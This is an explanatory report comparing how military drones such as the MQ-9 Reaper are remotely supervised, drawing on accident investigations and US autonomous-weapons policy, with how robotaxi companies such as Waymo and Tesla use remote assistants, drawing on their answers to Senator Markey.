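# Remote human supervision of military drones and its lessons for robotaxis

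## What remote supervision means for drones and robotaxis

Remote supervision means overseeing a vehicle from elsewhere while onboard software does some or all of the flying or driving. Armed forces have done it longest. Fong and Thorpe (2001), in *Vehicle Teleoperation Interfaces*, date pilotless aircraft to the early twentieth century. One of their examples is the US Army's RP-5, a 1941 practice target for anti-aircraft gunners that flew a pre-programmed route, with a person on the ground occasionally steering it by radio. By 2001, the Air Force's Predator could follow a flight plan by itself once airborne, with its crew connected by radio or satellite.

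Robotaxis, which are much newer, are cars that carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The hardware and software that drive the car are called its automated driving system. When the software can't resolve a situation, the car sends a request to company staff in a distant office. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studied drone crews before she turned to self-driving cars, argued in March 2026 that robotaxi companies are repeating the military's early mistakes. Whether she is right depends a good deal on what drone crews and remote robotaxi staff do during a shift.

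### The vocabulary

The terms come from robotics, the military and the car industry, and people in those fields do not always mean the same thing by them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control | A person sets goals for an automated system, watches or waits, and steps in when necessary | An engineer on Earth picks points for a Mars rover to reach, and the rover makes its own way between them |
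| Human in the loop | The system waits for a person's approval before it acts | A drone releases a missile only on the pilot's command |
| Human on the loop | The system acts unless a person stops it | An air-defence battery fires at an incoming rocket unless its operator vetoes the shot |
| Teleoperation (remote driving) | A distant person steers, accelerates and brakes in real time | A worker in an office drives a shuttle bus with a game controller |
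| Remote assistance | A distant person gives the vehicle information or advice while its own software keeps driving | An assistant confirms which lane a row of cones closes |
| Dynamic driving task | The real-time work of driving: steering, speed, watching the road and responding to it | Braking for a child who runs into the street |
| Minimal risk condition | A stable stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip | A truck parks on the shoulder after a sensor fails |

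Fong and Thorpe compare supervisory control to a supervisor's work with subordinates. The operator breaks a job into subtasks, and the robot carries out each one alone. For that to work, they add, the robot has to be able to keep itself safe while it pursues the goal. If it can't, the supervisor has to pilot it remotely with a poor view of its surroundings.

A person can be in the loop for some of a vehicle's decisions and on the loop for others. A Reaper's autopilot can hold a set altitude while the pilot only monitors it, but the aircraft will not fire until the crew gives the command.

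The car industry wrote its own definition of remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a letter to Senator Edward Markey, says that the self-driving truck company Aurora led the work on it at the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body that announced the best practice in 2023. Under that document, a remote assistant may offer information or advice but may not perform the dynamic driving task. Companies that insist their staff only advise are therefore using the industry's own definition. That doesn't make the definition wrong, but Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, doubts that a car which has called a human for help is still in autonomous mode.

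"Teleoperation" is the word most likely to mislead. Fong and Thorpe use it for everything from hand-flying to supervisory control, but acknowledge that others use it only for direct control. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, also uses the narrow sense. In its letter to Markey, it applies the word only to a human performing the dynamic driving task, and denies ever having used teleoperation in that sense. People who agree on all the facts could therefore still disagree about whether Waymo teleoperates its cars. The narrow sense is more useful for cars because it distinguishes steering a car from advising it.

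The minimal risk condition has no real counterpart in the air. Interiano explains that if nobody answers an Aurora truck's request for help, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. An aircraft in the same position has to keep flying or come down. Stopping a car still carries some risk, because a car stopped in a live lane is stable but obstructs traffic.

### A Reaper flight

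The MQ-9 Reaper is a remotely piloted aircraft that the US Air Force uses mainly for surveillance and secondarily for strikes. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper*, a fact sheet current as of January 2025, lists a basic crew of a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who works the sensors and guides the weapons. Both sit in a ground control station. Two such crews normally share a flight, which the Air Force calls remote split operations. A launch and recovery element near the airfield handles take-off and landing, and a mission control element in the United States flies the rest of the mission. This lets the Air Force send fewer people abroad.

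Some of the most detailed public accounts of remote supervision come from accident investigations. The flights described below therefore all ended in accidents, although most of what happened during them was routine. The main example is a 19-hour mission in US Central Command's region, which includes the Middle East. It ended with the loss of the aircraft on 31 August 2025, and the details come from the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*.

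The launch and recovery crew handles take-off, controlling the aircraft by direct radio while their antenna has it in line of sight. These crews can include contractors. The investigators describe Amentum, a publicly traded contractor, as a supplier of launch and recovery pilots and sensor operators, as well as mechanics. The crew can also be on a different continent from the people who take over from them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* covers a 2023 flight that one crew launched from Africa and another flew from an Air National Guard base in Ohio.

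The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a training flight in Nevada on 7 June 2016 describes a handover between two crews. They first discussed the transfer by telephone, and the launch crew left the aircraft holding at 8,500 feet and a set speed. At 22:27:11 Greenwich time the mission crew gained control and began a handover checklist, part of which covers lost link, the loss of the connection between aircraft and crew. The launch crew could still follow the flight from their own station but could no longer control it. About two minutes later the aircraft stalled and hit the ground. The trouble had begun when the mission crew unknowingly activated a preset altitude, which no rule had required the crews to mention on the phone.

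During the long middle of a mission, the aircraft is over the horizon from its crew, so commands and video travel by satellite. In the 2025 case, the mission crew belonged to the 89th Attack Squadron at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, and their night seems to have been ordinary shift work. They filled in forms about personal risk factors, attended a group briefing on the weather and the plan, and relieved one another at the controls. The sensor operator had been at the station for eight hours when the pilot asked for a restroom break. The night supervisor, also a pilot, left the supervisor's desk and took over the controls after a short changeover briefing. The engine failed while the first pilot was out of the room, just after eight in the morning in South Dakota. The day supervisor had just arrived to relieve the night supervisor.

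People gathered quickly. The first pilot came back and acted as safety observer, and a second observer arrived to help with communications and checklists. The crew had a pilot who was observing take over the radio calls to air traffic control, and a liaison officer told the crew to try for a soft landing.

Normally, the launch and recovery crew takes back control near the airfield and lands the aircraft. This Reaper never got that far, and its mission crew chose a flat, isolated patch of desert and brought the aircraft down close to it, losing the link below 2,000 feet. The landing gear collapsed, and the aircraft was a total loss. The investigators blamed a chafed wire in the fuel control unit and found no fault with the crew's flying. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a landing at Kanoya Air Base in Japan in August 2023 describes a flight that did reach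 its runway. A launch and recovery pilot and sensor operator were at the controls, and the wheels touched down normally before the aircraft left the runway.

### A robotaxi trip

Suppose a Waymo car carrying a passenger across Phoenix reaches a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern (the cone example is from Waymo's *Fleet response*, 2024). The software cannot reliably determine which lane they close, so it sends a request. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the request goes only to an available assistant who is trained and certified for that type of question.

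The assistant has probably seen nothing of the trip until this point. The screen shows live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected, and the assistant can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The assistant then answers a question about which lane the cones close. The whole exchange takes seconds on average.

While the car waits for a remote assistant to reply, its software keeps using new sensor data. Waymo told Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant responds.

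When an answer isn't enough, an assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. On one narrow, blocked street, an assistant's guidance helped a car make room for a truck by using a private driveway, which the software normally avoids. The software checks each suggestion against current conditions and can reject or delay it. In a video cited in Waymo's letter, a car waits to follow a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross into its path, then sets off once the road is clear.

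The assistant then returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may well come from a different car. If the first car is still stuck, a roadside worker may have to retrieve it by hand. A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, deals with police and arranges towing.

This description comes from Waymo, which also picked the examples. Seven companies answered Markey's inquiry, and the senator told reporters that none disclosed how often its staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging how typical the cones example is.

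### How many cars, how many people

The Reaper needs two people for one aircraft, and more when something breaks. Robotaxi companies instead have each person cover many cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team, and 3,000 cars ("over 3,000" in the letter to Markey of the same date). That is roughly 43 cars per person. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour an assistant was on duty. About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines.

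The figure of 43 cars per assistant is only a rough guide to workload. Waymo's assistants do not watch a set of cars, and some of the fleet will be charging or parked at any moment. Their work is more like answering a telephone helpline, where the strain depends on how many people call at once.

Waymo's fleet has grown since. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because cars had driven into closed construction zones, the Miami Herald reported. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 by October, with 20,000 planned for the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Use is rising too. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823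 driverless rides in California in September. That is about 357,000 a week in one state, nearly as many as Waymo reported for all its cities in February.

No newer count of the assistants seems to be public, though the ratio of assistants to cars matters more as the fleet grows. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 people on duty. With the same 70 people, each would support about 285 cars. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile have fallen and that it expects them to keep falling, so it presumably plans to have between 70 and 470 people on duty. Chinese companies also run large fleets, so the number of robotaxis worldwide is well above Waymo's 4,000.

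### What Cummings argues

Cummings is now a robotics professor at George Mason University. She worked in Navy flight operations around the time of the Gulf War, and later, as a doctoral student, sat beside drone operators in their trailers to study how to improve remote supervision. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarises her article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. She names five areas where the military had problems early on and where she sees robotaxi companies having them too: communication delay, workstation design, workload, training, and contingency planning.

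A few weeks earlier, Waymo had rejected a related comparison, which likened its assistants to aircraft dispatchers. In a statement by another former naval aviator, the company argued that a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while an assistant answers a question and moves on. This seems a fair description of the job, and it separates the assistants even further from a Reaper crew, who may spend a whole shift with one aircraft. It is less clear how much this helps Waymo's case, because someone who joins partway through a situation avoids the boredom of watching but also misses what led up to it.

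It is just as hard to say which job the other differences make harder. A robotaxi can usually stop, which no aircraft in flight can do. But during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Cummings recalled in Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer*, Waymo's cars stopped to wait for their remote operators and gridlocked the city. A robotaxi also drives itself, which might reduce the demands on its remote staff, but the Office of Senator Markey concludes that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter safeguards on remote assistance than one with a human backup on board. A robotaxi crash can also hurt people in or around the car, whereas the Reapers lost in South Dakota's care, in Nevada and at Kanoya injured no one, though they cost the Air Force tens of millions of dollars.

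So for each of Cummings's five areas, we need to find out whether the cause of the trouble with drones also exists in a robotaxi service and, if it does, whether the car's ability to drive and stop by itself is enough to prevent injuries.

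## Deciding what a military drone does on its own

A drone crew's work depends on what the aircraft does without them, which varies a good deal between drones. A mission has four layers of work: keeping the aircraft stable, following a route, managing the mission (what to look at, for how long, what to do when something breaks) and releasing a weapon. Calling a whole aircraft "autonomous" is not very informative, because software can take over one layer and leave the others to people.

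| Layer | Predator | Global Hawk | MQ-9 Reaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the aircraft stable | Autopilot in cruise; pilot by hand for take-off and landing | Software, from take-off to landing | Autopilot in cruise, plus software that guards against stalls; pilot by hand when necessary |
| Following a route | Pilot steers or loads a flight plan | Software follows waypoints that planners set before take-off; pilot can change them | Pilot steers or loads a flight plan |
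| Managing the mission | Crew and commanders | Planners beforehand, then crew and commanders | Crew and commanders |
| Releasing a weapon | Pilot | Carries no weapons | Pilot |

Of the three, the Predator was the most like a model aeroplane flown over a very long radio link. Its pilots landed it by hand, using video from a camera in the nose. Schroer, who flew it for the Air National Guard, held in *Autonomous Warplanes* (2016) that neither the Predator nor the Reaper had any significant autonomy, except that each could follow a preset route home after losing contact with its crew. Schroer thought them less automated than most aircraft with a pilot on board. He uses "autonomy" strictly, for a machine that assesses its surroundings and chooses what to do in light of a goal. The Predator could follow a flight plan in 2001, but this does not meet his definition, because an aircraft on a flight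 plan will keep to it in bad weather unless the pilot steps in.

The Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance aircraft, has no control stick. Planners set out the flight as a series of waypoints with instructions, and a pilot monitors it and makes changes with a keyboard and mouse. People still make the decisions, but they make many of them before take-off, and their mistakes can go unnoticed until much later. In December 1999, a Global Hawk was taxiing after a safe landing at Edwards Air Force Base in California when it began to speed up, because its mission plan contained a taxi speed of 155 knots. It failed to make a turn, ran off the runway and collapsed its nose gear. A pilot taxiing by hand would have been very unlikely to make that mistake. Kevin Williams of the Federal Aviation Administration included the case in a 2004 review of drone accidents.

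The MQ-9 is more like the Predator. Its pilot has a stick and throttle and can hand the steering to an autopilot, and newer equipment lets the aircraft take off and land automatically.

Schroer wanted the Air Force to go much further, mainly because the communications link was vulnerable. Every command and every picture passed through a few ground stations and satellites, and a single thunderstorm could put a large share of the fleet out of action. An aircraft that makes more decisions on board needs the link less. Reducing that dependence has since become much more urgent in Ukraine, where the enemy jams the link.

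### Ten levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew up the best-known scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. They made it for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The table follows a shorter version that Sheridan published in 2000 with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens.

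| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it judges this necessary |
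| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Level 5 is management by consent, which corresponds roughly to a human in the loop. Level 6 is management by exception, which corresponds roughly to a human on the loop. If the operator doesn't respond because they are distracted, confused or in the restroom, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

Which of the two is safer therefore depends on what happens if nobody acts. If a missile is flying towards a base, waiting for consent may lead to deaths. If a drone has found what may be an enemy truck, waiting usually means missing an opportunity. A car that waits may block a traffic lane.

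Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared control by hand, by consent and by exception by having twelve people supervise one, two or four simulated drones in a search for targets. The software's advice was always right for some participants and wrong 5% of the time for the others. Participants performed clearly better by consent than by either alternative, plausibly because having to approve each step makes people look at it. But the experiment was small and simulated, and an operator with far more vehicles might start approving everything.

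The 2000 paper also addressed a weakness in the scale. A computer can gather information, interpret it, choose an action and carry it out, and each of these steps can be at a different level. So a person may have to approve the action (level 5 for the choice) while relying completely on the computer to interpret the information. The approval is then about as reliable as the computer's interpretation. This matters more for weapons than for engines, but an engine failure is easier to follow as an example.

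### Ten minutes without an engine

The Reaper lost on 31 August 2025 shows how several levels coexist in one aircraft. At 14:03:43 Greenwich time its engine began to lose power, although the crew in South Dakota had not touched anything. The fuel shutoff valve normally closes when the crew commands an engine shutdown from the ground station, and only the crew should give that command. U.S. Air Force investigators think that stray voltage from the chafed wire closed the valve instead. Nobody could examine the valve, because US forces had destroyed the wreck. The evidence comes from the flight data, which the manufacturer, General Atomics, matched in its laboratory by suddenly closing such a valve.

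The software reacted before the crew could have done much. Within seconds, the engine's electronic controller detected faults and switched to a backup mode. The aircraft tried to restart its engine at 14:03:50 and again at 14:09:31. Its stall protection also came on twice during the descent, when the aircraft flew close to its minimum speed. These actions were all at level 7 or above, since nobody had to approve them.

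In normal mode the controller adjusts the fuel flow by itself, but in backup mode the pilot's throttle lever controls it directly. The automation therefore returned control of the fuel flow to the pilot at the start of an emergency. That made no difference here because no fuel was reaching the engine, but with a milder fault the pilot would have had to notice the change quickly and fly accordingly.

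The pilot, who had taken over the controls shortly before, went through the emergency steps for an engine failure and then the checklist. At 14:10:36 the crew tried a manual restart, allowing for the backup mode. When this failed, they judged that they had enough height for another attempt, which the checklist did not require, but that failed too. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, puts the whole unpowered flight at nearly ten minutes.

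Meanwhile, the crew looked for a place to land. They changed the landing site a few times to protect the aircraft and avoid populated areas, and chose to land with the wheels down. The flight data show that the control surfaces responded to every command. When the link dropped near the ground, the crew disabled the command link and finished their checklist.

This division seems sensible because restarting an engine is urgent and engineers can specify the steps years in advance. Choosing between two patches of desert depends on the terrain, who might live there and how important it is to recover the aircraft. The investigators' account gives no sign that the software offered the crew a landing site, so that decision was at level 1.

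Nobody had told the crew that the aircraft was on its first flight after an engine change. The Air Force requires a check flight after such a change for most aircraft types, but not for the MQ-9. The human factors the investigators listed as relevant included inadequate planning or briefing, inadequate guidance, and an automated system that created a hazard, but they did not explain how each applied. It is hard to see how knowing about the engine change would have saved the aircraft, though it might have made the crew more watchful.

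### Who may decide to fire

The Reaper was still carrying its weapons when it hit the ground. It had tried to restart its engine on its own, but it could not have released a missile without a human command. Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) traces the directive to Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, in November 2012. The January 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

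Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. By these definitions, a weapon under management by exception is autonomous even though a person is watching it.

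The directive requires two rounds of approval by senior officials for most autonomous weapons. It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the earlier policy, and it does not appear in the 2023 text either.

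- **Before formal development**, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets.
- **Before fielding**, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. By then, tests must have covered realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions off, and engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

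The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from its operator. This fallback is the closest the directive comes to a car's minimal risk condition, and it is possible because a weapon, unlike the aircraft carrying it, can usually just not fire.

The exemptions from senior review are wide and include semi-autonomous weapons. They also cover supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack, provided the weapons target equipment, not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of drones. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in urgent cases. The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided ones, so it seems to have little bearing on a Reaper whose sensor operator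 holds a laser on the target.

Critics object mostly to the lack of transparency. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and few waivers, and noted that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report waivers to congressional committees, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, and the Emerging Technology Observatory gives the deadline as 30 days. Those reports may stay partly classified.

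The word "appropriate" has no formal definition either. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 this was deliberate, because the right amount of human judgment varies with the situation. That reasoning has some merit, since an operator facing a salvo of rockets can't deliberate the way one watching a house can, but leaving the word undefined also makes the rule hard to break.

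### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery fits the exemption for defensive weapons fairly well. The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and its computer can find, classify and engage them with very little human help. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

A Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado on 23 March as the jet returned to base. The Ministry of Defence in London published its findings the next year. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the criteria for that classification were very broad. The battery sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired. They lacked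 the communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the jet would probably have changed course and the computer would have stopped classifying it as a missile.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). A false track appeared that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. Headquarters ordered the battery to bring its launchers to readiness, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, without anyone giving an order to shoot. People could have stopped it, but they had only seconds because a ballistic missile appeared to be on its way, and they did not realise that the system was about to fire.

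In the Hornet case, the operators had a veto but too little time to use it. Accounts often describe the Tornado case the same way, but it looks more like consent, because by the ministry's account the crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves. They had a minute to decide and accepted a wrong label for the jet. A longer delay would have helped only because the jet was about to turn, which the crew could not have known.

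A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic, which suited the heavy missile attacks it was designed for. In Iraq, though, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among about 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The task force wanted operators to be more involved, friendly aircraft to be better identified, and units to share information better. The improvements in identification and sharing seem at least as important as operator involvement, because an operator who sees only the computer's label can do little except delay the decision. Waymo's remote assistants have one advantage over such an operator, because they also see camera video.

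### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The order followed a dispute in which, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated text seems to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to what the Pentagon requires.

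Friendly fire has come up again in this debate. In a June letter, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon how the new directive would protect American troops from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and from software that only recommends targets. Gallego also doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. A Senate committee has approved a draft defence bill that would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law, so the Pentagon could not drop it on its own.

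Gallego was right to include software that recommends targets. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April that gives AI a larger role in designating targets. The directive's categories depend on who selects a target. If software lists the targets and an officer approves each one, the weapon can still count as semi-autonomous, even though the officer is in a position like that of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

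### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack alone

Most drones over Ukraine are less automated than Predator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission as needing a pilot for every drone, plus an engineer and someone to watch the sensor and electronic warfare feeds. The pilot usually steers by live video. Jamming tends to break the link near the target, as does a hill or row of trees when the drone descends behind it. The drone then often misses.

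Terminal guidance is meant to cover this last stretch. The pilot flies towards the target, marks it on the screen and hands control to onboard software, which keeps the marked object in view and steers into it, with or without a link. Under Directive 3000.09 such a drone is semi-autonomous, because the operator has selected the target and the software only homes in on it.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Even if the estimate is somewhat generous, an effect this large explains why both armies want the technology. But the estimate covers only hits on the chosen object, not how often pilots chose the right one.

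With terminal guidance, the pilot makes a narrow but important decision to attack a particular object at a particular moment, based on a few seconds of often poor video from a moving drone. Once the link is lost, the pilot can't reverse that decision, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. Artillery crews have always worked under a similar limit, since nobody can recall a shell. The new difficulty is that the drone's software, unlike a shell, may lose the marked object and switch to something similar nearby.

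Other drones do more after the link fails. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could then adjust their paths without a signal, and identify and prioritise targets by computer vision. If Ukrainian intelligence is right, Russia's V2U can find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

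The boundary between these cases is blurred, as an example from Just Security shows. A commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The commander approved the attack based on reconnaissance that is now out of date, so it is unclear whether the drones may hunt the area for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation.

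### The Air Force's uncrewed fighters

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. Two prototypes first flew in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. Anduril said nobody flew its jet by stick and throttle, even on the first flight. The jet followed its mission plan and landed at the push of a button while an operator watched. General Atomics reported in February 2026 that its jet had flown with mission software from Collins Aerospace while an operator on the ground sent it commands.

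Software stabilises the drone, handles its route and manages part of the mission. A fighter pilot would assign a task, such as searching an area of sky, and the drone would work out how to fly it. People are supposed to keep control of weapons. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, told the Associated Press in 2024 that there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. "Oversight" could mean that the software needs a person's approval before it acts (consent) or that it acts unless a person stops it (exception). The difference will matter a good deal to a pilot who is also flying a fighter in combat.

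Militaries can choose to use less autonomy than a weapon has. Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. Software settings and procedures impose such restrictions, so a commander under pressure could lift them much faster than engineers could build a new aircraft.

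*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues that AI should inform decisions to fire but leave them to people, who can judge intent and context. As a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised fire on what radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated was the enemy. The fire wounded two Rangers. Ramos concludes that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports. The incident supports using AI to inform such decisions better than it supports leaving them to people, since a person with a great deal of context made the mistake.

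Ramos also grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and in structured airspace, where there is less clutter than on a city street. That is probably true for telling an aircraft from the background, but telling a friendly aircraft from an enemy one is harder. The Tornado and the Hornet were both flying when they were mistaken for enemy targets.

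## Deciding what a robotaxi may ask and a remote human may order

In the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a computer recommends an action and a person decides whether to go ahead. Most robotaxi companies reverse these roles, so that a remote assistant recommends and the car's software decides. They present the software's power to refuse as a main protection against the assistant's mistakes. That protection works only if the software can recognise a mistake, and it failed to recognise one in front of a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

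### A request, step by step

Waymo set out its procedure in its letter to Markey, but kept the exact limits of the system confidential.

1. **The software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation.** It may do this even when it could confidently proceed. Waymo's cars can treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, for instance, but sometimes request a "confirmation check" first, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre.
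2. **The request goes to a free assistant with the right certificate.** Simple requests include checking whether a car is occupied or clean. Suggesting a path around an obstacle is harder and needs a higher certificate. An assistant's account opens only the tools that the assistant has qualified to use.
3. **The assistant looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path.** Usually the car has already settled the matter for itself.
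4. **The software checks any advice against current conditions.** Waymo says it tests this function in every software release.
5. **The car follows the advice, delays it or refuses it.** Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends the arrangement, adds that the software can also ask for clarification if the advice doesn't match what it detects.

Waymo uses the third step to argue that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software drives. This is partly right, since a question the car answers for itself is weak evidence that it depends on humans. The requests that matter are those where the car is still waiting when the answer arrives, and Waymo has not published their number either.

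A Waymo car does not need an answer to every request it sends. After a collision, it asks a remote assistant to confirm what happened, but Waymo designed it to pull over with or without the confirmation. The software also does all the emergency braking and swerving, because no assistant could answer in time. Waymo has not published a list of the questions for which the car will wait for an answer.

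The procedure also depends on its first step, the car's request for help. If the software is wrong but confident, it may never send a request, and then even a very good remote assistant cannot help. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, regards this as the more dangerous failure. His *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* gives the example of a car that misses a pedestrian because of an unusual clothing colour.

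### What each company lets its staff do

Markey asked seven companies the same questions, and their answers from February and March 2026 allow a rough comparison. All seven said their software could refuse unsafe advice or would act only within safe limits. They differed on whether a person could ever move the vehicle directly.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Direct control of movement |
|---|---|---|
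| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the car proposes | None |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path, or direct it to move or stop | None |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet; assess a scene or suggest a path on request | None |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | A prompt to creep forward at 2 mph, unused outside training as of February 2026 |
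| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards | Steering and speed, starting at 2 mph or less and never above 10 mph |

"Advice only" covers different kinds of help. A May Mobility assistant has no access to the steering or brakes but can approve a choice that takes the car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, which is closer to giving permission than advice. Interiano compared Aurora's staff to the dispatchers who support human truck drivers, for instance by telling them about an unusual road closure.

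Motional's cars usually stop and send a proposed plan with the request, so the assistant has something definite to judge. Companies rarely publish figures on what their remote staff are asked about, but Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, such as a blocked lane. Better software had cut that share to about 6% by March 2026. Motional did not give the total number of interactions. The remaining ones presumably involve less routine judgments.

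Waymo built its exception for a car that has stopped in a dangerous place, the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to move forward, but only a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic.

Tesla goes much further and lets its staff take direct control as a last resort, when other remedies have failed and the car's software grants access. The car must first check the quality of the connection and its own condition. Tesla says staff can then move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. This is teleoperation in the narrow sense of the word, and the other six companies told Markey they do not use it. It is apparently more common in China. Changing Lanes names Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide as users there.

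Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that three crashes with a Tesla operator driving remotely have since come to light. In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward, so an operator took over, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another Austin car hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. The crash report filed with NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, confirms that the software had stopped the car before the operator took over. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. In May, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

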